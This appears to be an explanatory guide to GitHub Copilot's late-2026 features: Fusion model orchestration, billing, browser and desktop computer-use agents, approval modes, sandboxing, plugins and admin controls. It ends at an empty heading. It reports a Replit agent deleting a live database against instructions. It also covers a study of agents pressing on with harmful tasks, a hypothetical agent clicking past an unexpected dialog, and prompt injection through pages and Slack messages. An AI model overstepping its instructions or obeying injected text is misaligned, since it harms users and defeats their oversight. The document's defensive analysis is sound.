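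The gain would probably be smaller in practice, even with a perfect judge, because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

Models also have known weaknesses as judges. They can favor their own answers or similarly written ones, and their verdict may change if the answers are reordered. A confident explanation can also lead them to overrate faulty code. A developer can reduce the first problem by asking for a second opinion from a model whose maker produced none of the models being compared.

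It can also be hard to tell which criteria a judge uses. When the rival code editor Cursor added a similar feature in version 2.2, a user asked on its forum whether the judging was based on the size of the change, the coding style, the design or the cost of the model. Those criteria can easily conflict. For example, the smallest change to the shop's code might be the checkout-page check, which doesn't work.

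For most coding tasks, it is better to run the tests on every result before asking the judge for a verdict. This takes little effort and removes plainly broken attempts. The judge can then help with qualities that tests rarely cover, such as readability. The developer still has to read the recommended change, and may have to read the others to choose well. With three results, Compare Models can triple the amount of reviewing, which already limits how many agents one person can supervise.

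### How Copilot Fusion chooses a workflow

Copilot Fusion requires less work from the developer, who selects it in the model picker and gets back a single result. GitHub first released it in early September as a research preview called HydraFusion. Mitchell (2026) reported in *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding* that developers could turn it on through an experimental setting in Copilot CLI. GitHub extended the preview to VS Code and the Copilot app at the end of the month (GitHub, 2026).

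Auto picks one model per request. Fusion can also use several models within a turn, in one of three workflows:

- **Single:** One model does the whole task.
- **Cascade:** A cheaper model tries first. A quality check then either accepts its work or passes the task to a stronger model, which starts afresh.
- **Critique:** One model writes a draft, another reviews it, and the first revises it if the reviewer asks for changes.

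GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes the choice among them as an optimization problem. The system uses scores for reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use to find the simplest workflow that should produce a good enough result. GitHub's engineers found the rules for this choice with beam search, a method that tries many candidates and keeps only the most promising at each step.

For the shop, Fusion might use a single model to correct a spelling mistake in the confirmation email. It might try a cascade for the rounding error in the discount function, since a cheap model has a good chance of fixing it. A critique would be better suited to changing every price from dollars to cents, because the main danger is that one model misses a place that still uses dollars.

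In a critique, the reviewer comes from a different model family than the writer. This probably makes it less likely that both miss the same problems or that the reviewer favors its own style. But the reviewer can't change files or use tools. It might notice that the email code still expects dollars, but it can't run the tests to check. The writer also revises only once, so the reviewer doesn't check the revision for mistakes.

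The models that write code work in the developer's project under the usual permission rules. If the developer cancels the workflow or the result fails validation, HydraFusion applies no changes.

### GitHub's tests of HydraFusion

Before the preview, GitHub tested HydraFusion offline on three sets of coding tasks, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as baselines. It measured the share of tasks that each system solved correctly and estimated the cost of the whole workflow, including drafts, reviews, retries and work passed to stronger models. Its published table compares the best tuned version of HydraFusion with Opus 5:

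| Benchmark | Tasks | Share solved, compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost, compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Complex jobs in a terminal that take several steps | 4.9 points higher | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | Difficult fixes across large codebases | 1.5 points lower | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench | GitHub's internal set, taken from real Copilot sessions with several turns | 0.1 points lower | 65% lower |

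The cost reductions are large on all three, while the differences in tasks solved are small. The previous version of TerminalBench had 89 tasks, so if version 2.1 is about the same size, HydraFusion led by four or five tasks. GitHub treated gaps of a few points as normal variation when it compared Copilot CLI with rival tools, and these gaps may be normal variation too. The results suggest that HydraFusion roughly matched Opus 5 for less money.

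Even that result may be somewhat optimistic, because GitHub used the same three benchmarks to improve HydraFusion. Rules tuned repeatedly on a set of tasks tend to do better on those tasks than on new ones. GitHub said it tried to improve results across all three benchmarks rather than on any one, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

GitHub also acknowledged that TerminalBench 2.1 was close to saturation, meaning top systems already solve most of it. During development, failures in the test software spoiled some runs, and GitHub left those runs out of the record. Every model ran at medium reasoning effort, so the results don't show how HydraFusion would compare with Opus 5 at its highest setting.

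GitHub also warned that the figures depended on the models and prices at the time. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 costs 20 percent less than Opus 5 for new input and output, and 60 percent less for cached input. Any saving measured against Opus 5 therefore overstates what a developer would save by switching from Opus 5.5 to Fusion, unless Fusion's costs have fallen as much.

For the preview, GitHub recommended large, clearly defined tasks that a developer could hand over in a single prompt. It planned to work on longer conversations next.

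### What changed at general availability

On October 28, GitHub (2026) made the system generally available on all Copilot plans and renamed it Copilot Fusion. It now combines HydraFusion's workflows with the model selection from Auto. Developers choose among three levels: Standard for everyday coding, High for harder tasks, and Max for the most demanding. GitHub moved people who used Auto or HydraFusion in the preview to the corresponding level.

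Administrators can limit which models Fusion uses or make Fusion the default. On November 17, GitHub (2026) extended Fusion to github.com, Visual Studio and test versions of its phone apps. It also added a model to each level, including Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 for Standard.

In GitHub's announcement, an AT&T engineer said that developers there used to pick a powerful model for a hard task and forget to switch back, and that Fusion Standard had reduced the company's token use. The quotation includes no figures, and GitHub chose the customer, but the habit is believable and automatic selection should help with it.

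#### Outside tests

The testing company Artificial Analysis tried Fusion Max in Copilot CLI at launch. Its Coding Agent Index gives equal weight to three benchmarks, which cover software engineering, work in a terminal, and technical questions about code. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) compares Fusion with Claude Code and with Devin Fusion, a rival system that also combines models:

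| System | Index score | FrontierCode (software engineering) | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Fusion Max | 60 | 51 | $5.59 | 7.2 million |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at maximum effort | 62 | 56 | $11.42 | About 14 million |
| Devin Fusion with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 54 | $8.00 | About 10 million |

Copilot led the terminal benchmark with a score of 71 but scored only 57 on questions about code, which placed it between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer who mainly wants explanations of an unfamiliar codebase may do better with another system.

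The cost figures also make it hard to attribute all of Copilot's saving to Fusion. Copilot's cost per million tokens was about 78 cents, nearly the same as for the other two, so its saving in this test came almost entirely from using fewer tokens rather than from sending work to cheaper models. Choosing a suitable model or workflow can reduce token use, but so can a more efficient harness, and Copilot CLI had already used fewer tokens than its rivals in most of GitHub's tests with identical models. Testing Opus 5.5 alone in Copilot CLI would help separate the two effects.

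*GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) distinguishes these results from the more impressive numbers Microsoft publicized. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promoted savings of up to 77 percent. That figure comes from GitHub's own tests on DeepSWE, in which Fusion High and Max also beat comparable models by up to 8.7 points. Those tests are more relevant to the effect of Fusion itself because they used Copilot's harness, but both figures are best cases. GitHub also said that Fusion Max took about 40 percent less time per task than Claude Code in the Artificial Analysis test, but the published article on that test did not include times.

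Fusion has since moved to the top of the index. 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), a Chinese news report from early December, says Fusion scored 60 on version 2.1 of the index. Google's Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Neon scored 59, and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58. Fusion cost $4.13 per task, 67 percent less than the $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5, which is not one of the two systems ranked just behind Fusion.

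A one-point lead on the index is tiny. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the terminal benchmark has 66 tasks, and each system attempts every task three times. A system that solved two more tasks on all three attempts would gain a point on the index.

GitHub reported in November that Fusion Max solved 71.2 percent of tasks on the public leaderboard for the same terminal benchmark, 5.4 points more than Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. It cost 57 percent less than Opus 5.5 and 88 percent less than Fable 5.2. Together, these tests are good evidence that Fusion Max can come close to the best coding agents for much less money. There is less evidence about the cheaper Standard and High levels, or about long sessions in which a developer keeps correcting the agent.

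### When a cascade saves money

Suppose an attempt with a small model costs 1 unit and an attempt with a large one costs 5. In a cascade, the small model tries every task and the large model gets a share *p* of them. If the quality check is free, the average cost is

1 + 5*p*

The large model alone costs 5 units, so the cascade is cheaper when *p* is below 0.8. If the cascade passes 30 percent of tasks to the large model, it costs 2.5 units, half as much as using the large model alone. At 90 percent, it costs 5.5 units, so the developer would save money by starting with the large model.

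In the pool that Artificial Analysis listed for Fusion, the ratio of 1 to 5 matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, since Astra costs five times as much for every kind of token. In general, a cascade is cheaper when *p* is below 1 minus the ratio of the small model's cost to the large model's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5, so a cascade saves money only if Sonnet passes fewer than half the tasks to Opus. For a cascade from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Astra, the limit on *p* is 99 percent.

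These limits assume that both models use the same number of tokens. They are also slightly too high because they leave out the cost of the quality check. If the check costs a quarter of a unit, the limit for Sol and Astra falls from 80 to 75 percent.

GitHub's launch posts don't include the share of tasks that Fusion passes to the larger model. A low share is good only if the check is reliable. Suppose Sol solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the check sends 25 of its 30 failures and 5 of its correct solutions to Astra. The cascade costs half as much as using Astra for every task, but it also accepts five wrong answers, some of which Astra might have got right. A stricter check would catch more of these errors but cost more, because it would also send more correct solutions to Astra.

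#### Cascades and parallel attempts compared

For example, an agent might read 100,000 new input tokens and a million cached ones, and write 20,000 tokens. This would cost $0.60 with Sol and $3.00 with Astra, excluding the charge for storing text in the cache. Copilot measures use in AI credits worth one cent each, so the two attempts would cost 60 and 300 credits. The table uses an assumed cost of 1 unit for a judge, because a judge reads the finished changes without doing the task itself.

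| Method | Units | AI credits |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 1 | 60 |
| Cascade that passes up 20% of tasks | 2 | 120 |
| Three Sol attempts and a judge | 4 | 240 |
| Astra alone | 5 | 300 |
| Cascade that passes up every task | 6 | 360 |
| Three Astra attempts and a judge | 16 | 960 |

Three Sol attempts and a judge cost as much as a cascade that escalates 60 percent of its tasks to the second stage. Parallel attempts always cost the full amount, even when the first model would have been enough, and Synthesize adds more. But they take only as long as the slowest attempt plus the judge, while a task that reaches the second stage of a cascade has to wait for the first to finish.

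A developer who chooses between them should also consider the consequences of a mistake. Paying nearly $10 to compare three designs for the shop's new payment system could be sensible if it prevents a week of rework. A test can show whether Sol fixed the rounding error, and the developer can try Astra if it didn't. This is also a cascade, with the test as a free and fairly reliable quality check.

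Switching models costs more in long conversations, because one model generally can't use text that a provider has cached for another. If a 100,000-token conversation moves from Sol to Astra, the input for Astra's first reply costs about $1.00, compared with $0.10 if the conversation were already cached for Astra. This may be one reason GitHub recommended single-prompt tasks for the preview and listed caching among the things it still wanted to improve.

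### How Copilot bills for this

GitHub has billed for Copilot by the token since June 1, 2026, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Each plan includes an allowance of AI credits, which companies on the Business and Enterprise plans pool among their users. Use beyond the allowance costs the same listed rate per token. Some people with older annual plans still pay by the request, with a multiplier for each model.

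Fusion has no separate price. GitHub charges each participating model's standard rate, so developers pay for drafts that fail the quality check, as well as for reviews and revisions. VS Code's guide warns that a workflow with several models can use more credits than a single request.

People on paid plans get a 30 percent discount on the models Fusion uses. With the discount, a cascade that starts with Sol and escalates every task to Astra would cost 4.2 units instead of the 6 calculated earlier, less than the 5 units for choosing Astra directly. While the discount lasts, a Fusion cascade between these two models is therefore cheaper than Astra alone however often it escalates, as long as the quality check costs little. GitHub describes the offer as temporary, so a team testing Fusion now should budget for next year at full price. A $700 bill would become $1,000 without the discount.

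Since July, Business and Enterprise users have been able to see their total credit use for the billing period in the Copilot status menu. Developers can avoid charges beyond their plan's allowance by setting a $0 budget for AI credits, but only if they also turn on the option to stop usage when they reach the budget.

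## Agents that operate browsers and desktop apps, and how their actions are approved

An agent's tools determine what it can change, whichever model the developer picks. At the start of 2026, an agent in VS Code mostly edited files and ran terminal commands. By Universe, it could also test a website in the editor's built-in browser, share an interactive panel with the developer, and click through other programs on the computer. Over the same months, Microsoft and GitHub reworked the rules for approving agents' actions, which can now do damage in more places if the agent makes a mistake.

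### From the terminal to the browser

Even with only a terminal, an agent can run commands that install software, delete files or contact a server. In the April releases, GitHub (2026) extended agents' access to any terminal the developer has open. An agent can now read an error in the terminal where the developer started the shop's website, and type there.

Agents working on websites need a browser as well as a terminal, because the code can pass its tests while the page looks wrong. Copilot used to rely on external MCP tools to control a browser, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code v1.110 Insiders* (2026). VS Code now has its own browser tools, which were generally available and on by default by July 1 (GitHub, 2026).

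Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents* describes a loop in which the agent changes the code, runs the application, tests it in the browser and fixes the problems it finds. The mix-up between cents and dollars that caused the error in the shop's confirmation email could also affect the checkout page. An agent that opens the page, adds an item and enters a discount code would see the wrong price, even if the discount function passes its own tests. The agent can also take screenshots, read the browser's error messages, and run a script when it has to repeat many steps.

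The agent opens pages in fresh sessions, without the cookies that keep the developer signed in to websites. It can't read the developer's own tabs until the developer selects "Share with Agent", and it can't give itself access to the camera, microphone or location. Sharing a tab removes much of this protection, because if the developer is signed in to a payment provider there, for example, the agent can act with the developer's account.

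Developers can also restrict which sites the browser tools can reach. This filter was off by default in August, according to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*, and turning it on without listing any sites blocks every site.

### Canvases

Version 1.142 introduced canvases, interactive panels that an agent and a developer share. They are still in preview. The shop's developer might use one to show every discount code with its start and end dates, correct a date in the panel, and have the agent update the source code to match.

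Developers can create canvases or get them from plugins. They open a canvas from the same menu that adds files to a chat. Since version 1.145, an experimental feature has also let them pin it to the sidebar of the Agents window. Microsoft warns in its notes, which Releasebot reprints, that plugins can run code on the developer's machine.

### How computer use works

Some programs have no commands, API (an interface through which other software can control them) or MCP server, so people can operate them only through windows and buttons. GitHub (2026) released computer use for these programs on October 1, first in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app. It came to VS Code four weeks later, in version 1.144.

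The agent reads a program's accessible content, meaning the labels, buttons and text fields the program describes for screen readers, and also looks at an image of the screen. On a Mac, the user first has to grant the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions. If a program describes its windows poorly, the agent has to depend on the image, where it can more easily mistake one button for another.

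The agent can click, type, press keys, scroll and drag. It works in the same loop it uses for files and commands, except that the model gets a new view of the window after each action.

Computer use runs on macOS and Windows, and only in Copilot sessions on the developer's own computer, not in cloud sessions or on remote servers. GitHub tells developers to turn it on by enabling the setting `chat.agentHost.computerUse.enabled`, restarting VS Code and typing `/computer on` in a Copilot session. An agent can also ask for permission to turn it on when a task needs it. Computer use then stays on until someone types `/computer off`, even after the task is finished.

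Copilot asks for approval before it controls an app. The developer can choose to always allow that app, and can review or reset these choices later.

#### A task in an old accounting program

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper records stock in an old Windows accounting program that has no API. Three counts are wrong after a delivery, and the correct ones are in `delivery.csv`. GitHub advises users to describe the outcome, the apps involved and any constraints. The developer therefore asks Copilot to use the file to correct the three counts in the accounting program, and not to post the changes to the accounts.

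1. The agent reads the file with its ordinary file tool, which needs no control of the desktop.
2. Copilot asks to control the accounting program. The developer agrees, but doesn't choose to always allow it.
3. The agent finds the field labeled "Product code", clicks it, types the first code and presses Enter.
4. It looks at the window again to check that the right product has opened. If the program were slow and the agent skipped this check, it might type the new count into the previous product's record.
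5. It replaces −3 with 12 and does the same for the second product.
6. At the third product, the program displays an unexpected question: "Recalculate open orders?" The request didn't cover this, so the agent should stop and ask. A less careful agent would click "Yes" to get the job done.
7. After the developer answers, the agent enters the last count and reads all three back. The developer compares them with the file and posts the changes.

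The instruction not to post gives the developer a final check only if the model follows it. Once the developer has approved the accounting program, the agent can press any button in it, including Post.

#### Why a command is better where one exists

If the accounting program could import a file by command, the agent could finish the job in one tool call. The developer could read the whole command before approving it, the program could report an error if the import failed, and the bookkeeper could run the same command after the next delivery. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's guide for its Codex app, likewise recommends the feature for tasks where command-line tools or structured integrations "aren't enough".

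Developers can also approve commands more narrowly than apps. They can approve one exact command, but letting an agent use an email program to find one message may also let it send or delete others. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that computer use runs on their actual desktop, so it has a different trust boundary from a sandboxed terminal. Claude Code flags apps that give access to a command line, files or system settings before the user approves them, and each approval lasts for one session.

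Copilot's "always allow" choice lasts longer. That may be reasonable for a drawing program, but it is a bad idea for a terminal app, file manager or password manager, because an agent could use one to reach nearly everything else.

### How reliably agents operate a computer

Tasks in a browser or desktop app take many small actions, and each one adds a chance of error. An agent that gets each action right 99 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes a 20-action task about 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per action, that falls to about 36 percent. Agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so real completion rates should be higher, but long tasks remain harder than short ones.

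The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites. When it was introduced in 2024, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks and the best model completed 12 percent. OpenAI reported 38 percent for its computer-using agent in January 2025. On a revised version of the test, Anthropic reported 61 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, slightly above the human figure.

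The companies that make the models published those last three scores, and both have since released stronger models. An agent that scores 75 percent still fails one task in four, and leaving a form half finished counts the same as sending it to the wrong customer. GitHub gave no success rate for Copilot's own computer use when it announced the preview.

Unwanted actions need a different kind of test. *Just Do It!?*, an October 2025 study by Erfan Shayegani and colleagues, tested whether agents press on when they should stop. Its 90 tasks included ambiguous requests, contradictory goals and requests that were harmful in context. On average, the nine models tested pressed on in about 81 percent of cases. The tasks were designed to provoke this behavior, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work, and the models are now more than a year old. But an unexpected question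 like the accounting program's is the kind of situation in which such an agent goes wrong.

Prompt injection can also cause agents to take unwanted actions. Someone puts text in a web page, email or document to redirect the agent, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Browser tools and computer use increase the risk because they expose agents to more content from strangers and give them more ways to act on it. Developers can reduce the possible damage by limiting what an agent can access while it reads untrusted material.

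### The permission levels

VS Code's approval terms have changed since the spring. GitHub introduced three levels in the March releases: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* now lists Manual permissions, Assisted permissions and Allow all for the Copilot harness. Manual replaces Default, and Allow all replaces Bypass Approvals. Autopilot is now a separate agent mode that approves everything, but remains a permission level in the old Local harness.

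The table shows what happens to three requests under the normal settings: listing the files in a folder, deleting an old price list, and downloading a file from a supplier's website with `curl`. The first four rows assume the terminal sandbox is off.

| Setting | `ls` | `rm old-prices.csv` | `curl` to the supplier's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual permissions | Runs | Asks the developer | Asks the developer |
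| Assisted permissions | Almost certainly runs | Runs if a model judges it safe; otherwise asks | Runs if a model judges it safe; otherwise asks |
| Allow all | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Autopilot | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Manual permissions with the sandbox on | Runs | Can run without asking, but only where the sandbox permits changes | Can run without asking, unless the sandbox blocks the address |

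**Manual permissions** are the default. Common commands that only read information run without approval, while VS Code's built-in rules require approval for riskier ones such as `rm`, `curl` and `chmod`. If the agent joins two commands, as in `npm test && rm old-prices.csv`, the line runs without approval only if the rules allow both. Developers can add their own rules, but a rule against a command makes VS Code ask for approval rather than block the command.

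When VS Code asks, the developer can approve a single use, the rest of the session, or all future sessions. Approving the beginning of a command, such as `npm run build`, also covers the same command with other arguments. Approving a website covers only that exact host, so approving `https://example.com` doesn't cover its subdomains. Approving a folder can cover the whole repository, although Copilot treats read and edit permissions separately.

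**Allow all** runs every tool call in the session without confirmation. Developers can also type `/yolo` for the same effect, or enable a global setting that removes the prompts in every project. Microsoft says the global setting "disables critical security protections".

**Autopilot** goes further than Allow all. It retries after errors and answers the agent's questions that would otherwise hold up the work, such as whether the discount function should round half cents up or down. In an experimental version, a second, smaller model checks after each turn whether the original request is complete.

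The other harnesses' own settings include an automatic reviewer for Codex's approval requests and a mode in which Claude only plans.

#### Worktrees skip the prompts

Sessions in a worktree always use Allow all, which could surprise careful developers. When the shop's developer ran three agents in one morning, the agent in the stock program's own folder paused for approval before running a database script. The two agents in worktrees would have run the same script without approval.

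A developer who follows Microsoft's advice to give each parallel change its own worktree therefore also loses the prompts. A worktree separates edits but doesn't restrict commands, so anyone who runs several agents this way should consider turning on the sandbox.

### What the terminal sandbox limits

Approval determines whether a command runs, and the sandbox limits what it can access while it runs, even under Allow all and Autopilot. Developers can restrict commands' access to files, the internet, local networks and Git credentials, according to GitHub (2026). Microsoft's software applies these restrictions through controls built into Windows, macOS and Linux.

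The sandbox was off by default in August. Turning it on can reduce the number of approval prompts, because the Copilot harness may approve a sandboxed command before it checks the developer's rules. A developer with a rule against `rm` may therefore see no prompt. If the sandbox allows changes in the project folder, the agent can delete the price list there. Git can restore the file only if the developer had committed it.

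Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because VS Code can misread a complicated command. The sandbox is more dependable because the operating system enforces it however the command is written. But it covers less, since it applies only to terminal commands and some local tools, not to actions such as clicking in an email program.

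GitHub announced on October 7 that the sandbox was generally available in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and VS Code sessions on the Agent Host. In November, Microsoft still labeled it a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. It's worth testing the restrictions before relying on them, especially on Windows.

### A model as the approver

Microsoft's assisted permissions are meant to reduce approval prompts without removing them entirely. Microsoft introduced them as an optional setting in July, explaining that repeated prompts can interrupt long tasks (*Visual Studio Code 1.130*, 2026). GitHub (2026) announced their general availability on October 26.

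When the agent wants to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address, a language model assesses the request. Clearly safe requests go ahead. If the model finds a higher risk, or can't determine the risk, the developer has to decide. An organization can allow this level while blocking Allow all.

The important unknown is how often the model approves something it shouldn't. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*, notes that GitHub has not published the exact rules for what counts as "clearly safe" or how often people later overrule the model. Rojas also quotes one newsletter's advice to treat the feature as "a probability, not a policy". Microsoft warns that the assessment can make mistakes, and asks users to confirm that they understand this the first time they select the feature.

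If a script runs Copilot CLI and requests both assisted permissions and blanket approval of all tools, the assisted permissions normally take precedence. Rojas reports that when Copilot can't turn them on, it prints a warning and continues. It presumably continues with blanket approval, which would remove the only check on a script running unattended.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar mode, in which a second model reviews actions. New terminal and VS Code sessions start in that mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Copilot still starts with Manual permissions.

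### More prompts or fewer

The argument for fewer prompts is that someone who has approved forty harmless commands will probably read the forty-first less carefully, so the prompt takes time without adding much safety. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission requests. That fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since most of the requests were probably fine and careful readers would have approved them too.

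The argument for keeping approval prompts is that even a tired user may notice a destructive command and stop it before it runs. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to make no changes. A prompt naming the database might have prevented the deletion.

Anthropic also tested its reviewing model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the model let 17 percent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent, and Copilot's model may do better or worse. Anthropic's model wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary requests.

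These figures allow a rough comparison of assisted and manual approval. If the model wrongly approves 17 percent of harmful requests, and the developer, who now sees only a few prompts, catches 90 percent of the rest, assisted approval stops about 75 percent of harmful requests (0.83 × 0.90). Manual approval is safer only if the developer would catch more than 75 percent while reading every prompt. A developer might well do that with one agent on a short task, but probably not with five agents running all afternoon.

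VS Code also has an experimental feature that leaves the decision with the developer. When a prompt asks for approval of a terminal command, a model adds a badge that marks the command as safe, in need of caution, or worth a careful review. This could help developers focus on the few prompts that matter, although a wrong "safe" badge might make them less careful than no badge.

The best permission level also depends on whether the developer can undo a mistake. In a sandboxed project with all its work committed to Git, a bad command usually takes a few minutes to fix, so frequent prompts add little. An agent that controls an email or accounting program can do things that Git can't reverse. Manual permissions are worth the interruptions there, and the developer should stay at the screen.

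## Connectors, the customization marketplace and administrators' controls

Permission settings limit what an agent can do with its tools, but developers can also give it new tools and instructions for using them. They can write these additions themselves or install ones that strangers wrote. The connectors and marketplace presented at Universe make it much easier to install strangers' additions, so companies have more to control.

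### Six ways to shape an agent

The online shop's project could use all six:

| Customization | What it is | Example | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Standing guidance in the prompt | "Store all prices in cents." | Copilot products, when a Copilot plugin supplies them as rules |
| Skill | Instructions, scripts and files for one kind of work | How to prepare a release of the shop | Agents from several companies |
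| Custom agent | A role with its own choice of tools | A release checker that can only read files | Copilot products |
| Hook | A command that runs at a set point in the agent's work | A script that stops a commit containing a password | Copilot products; other harnesses need their own version |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools to the agent | Queries on the stock database | Agents from several companies |
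| Plugin | A package of any of these | The release skill, the checker and the password hook together | Partly portable, depending on the contents |

Instructions take up space in every request, so they suit short rules that always apply. An agent normally loads only a skill's name and description until a task requires the rest, so a skill can be much longer.

Hooks differ from both because the harness runs them as programs. A hook script can reject a commit that contains a password even if the model overlooks an instruction never to commit one. According to GitHub (2026), developers have been able since March to use commands that begin with `/create-` to generate prompts, skills, agents and hooks from a conversation.

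Even portable pieces may need changes. Copilot CLI doesn't read `.vscode/mcp.json`, the file in which VS Code keeps a project's MCP servers, because it requires a different heading at the top. The shop's developer would have to convert the file to use the stock database tools in the terminal. Plugins are easier to share, since VS Code automatically finds those installed with Copilot CLI.

### Agent Plugins 1.0

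Developers could already publish one plugin for several companies' agents, but each agent needed its own manifest (a file describing the package) and folder layout. On August 6, 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard that removes most of that duplication. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. GitHub made support generally available on all Copilot plans on August 12 (*Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026).

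A plugin for the shop would have this layout:

```
plugin.json             the manifest
skills/                 skills for any compatible agent
mcp.json                MCP servers for any compatible agent
com.github.copilot/     custom agents, commands, rules and hooks for Copilot
```

Other companies' agents ignore the last folder, which keeps the package portable but can also remove a safeguard. If a colleague installs the shop's release plugin in Cursor, the release skill works but the password hook doesn't run. A check that must always run belongs on the server that receives the code, where it runs regardless of which agent anyone uses.

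Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as the launch clients. Claude Code is not on the list, although VS Code can also read plugins in Claude's format. The standard leaves installation, distribution and policy to each client, so a company that restricts plugins in Copilot has to restrict them separately in any other agent its developers use.

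### The Customization Marketplace

A plugin marketplace is a Git repository with a catalog of plugins. Anyone can create one, and a company can make a private one for its staff. VS Code, Copilot CLI and the Copilot app include a community marketplace called Awesome Copilot by default.

The Customization Marketplace from the Universe changelog is a VS Code page where developers can search several such sources at once. It also offers individual skills and MCP servers for developers who don't need a whole plugin. GitHub (2026) made a similar page in the Copilot app, the Customize tab, generally available in August, but VS Code's version is still a preview.

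To install a plugin, the developer opens Customizations, selects Browse, checks the publisher and contents, and selects Install. VS Code shows a trust prompt the first time a developer installs something from a marketplace. The prompt doesn't appear again for that marketplace's other plugins, so VS Code's guide tells developers to review each plugin and its updates themselves.

Many developers will probably skip that review. A plugin can contain scripts, server settings and long instructions, and reading them all may take longer than writing a simple skill. For a single rule or a short workflow, writing your own skill is often better.

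### Connecting Slack, Notion and other services

A connector gives Copilot access to an outside service, such as Slack, through an MCP server. According to GitHub's guide to MCP servers, GitHub handles the server's configuration and authentication. The developer chooses the service, signs in and approves the access. The connection then works in the other supported Copilot products without another sign-in.

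Adding a server by hand takes more work. In Copilot CLI, the developer enters a name, any keys the server needs, and either a web address or a command that starts it. Other products may need their own setup. Manual setup lets the developer use a server that GitHub doesn't offer, run it locally, and choose which of its tools the agent can use. Copilot makes all of them available unless the developer lists specific ones.

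GitHub's guide doesn't list what each connector can read or change, which depends on the tools the service provides, the access the developer approves, and what the developer's own account can reach. Microsoft Learn carries little risk because it is mostly public documentation. Slack and Notion hold private conversations and plans, and both companies' own MCP servers have offered tools for writing as well as reading. A developer should assume that an agent may be able to post a message or edit a page, unless the sign-in screen shows that it can't.

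Suppose the shop's support staff paste a customer's complaint into Slack, and the developer asks Copilot to read the channel and fix the bug. A prompt injection hidden in the complaint would reach the model along with the bug report. GitHub's checks on the Slack server can't prevent this, because the server is working correctly when it delivers the message.

On December 3, GitHub added 17 connectors to the more than 30 it already had, according to oaoage's *GitHub Copilot* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of GitHub's announcement. The additions include Trello, Azure DevOps and Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. Allowing connectors in general is therefore a much broader decision than allowing Slack alone.

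### What an organization can control

Administrators have three sets of controls. Managed settings apply across Copilot products, device policies apply to VS Code on company computers, and organization settings on GitHub apply to each person's account. If a managed setting and a device policy cover the same thing, VS Code uses the managed setting.

An administrator can put managed settings in `copilot/managed-settings.json` in the company's `.github-private` repository. According to GitHub, the Copilot client fetches and applies these settings when a developer signs in. Companies can also deliver the settings through their device management software.

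#### Plugins and marketplaces

GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describes three settings for plugins:

- `enabledPlugins` installs a named plugin for everyone or blocks it.
- `extraKnownMarketplaces` adds marketplaces to those that developers can browse.
- `strictKnownMarketplaces` limits installation to the marketplaces on a list and turns off the built-in ones. An empty list blocks them all.

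These controls predate the changelog's item "Strengthen existing plugin and marketplace controls". GitHub (2026) brought managed plugins to VS Code in early June, with version 1.122. Later that month, GitHub (2026) released the strict marketplace list as a public preview, and in August the existing settings were extended to Agent Plugins 1.0. It is unclear what the October item changed, because the current guides don't link any plugin or marketplace setting to version 1.144. Administrators should plan around the settings in the guides rather than expect a new control from Universe.

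#### The preview switch

Administrators on Business and Enterprise plans can turn off "Editor preview features" in GitHub's settings. This turns off the Customization Marketplace and the connectors in VS Code, and developers can't turn them back on. It also blocks the GitHub environments used for phone control.

The switch is easy to use, but it is too broad for a company that wants Slack without phone control. Such a company can allow preview features and then turn off individual ones with the device policies listed in VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*.

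The policy that turns off the marketplace page removes only the combined search, so developers can still find plugins through the older Plugins page. To stop them from installing plugins from unapproved sources, administrators need the strict marketplace list. Another policy, `ChatPluginsEnabled`, turns plugins off altogether.

#### MCP servers

Companies can also list the MCP servers that may run. A rule can match a remote server's address, a local server's exact command, or the server's name. Rules that match names are weak because whoever configures a server chooses its name. A developer could give any program an allowed name, such as "stock-database".

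The list doesn't cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles when those agents run in GitHub's cloud. GitHub recommends using a firewall there instead. Rules that block servers also don't apply to Copilot's own servers, including the one for GitHub.

#### Computer use

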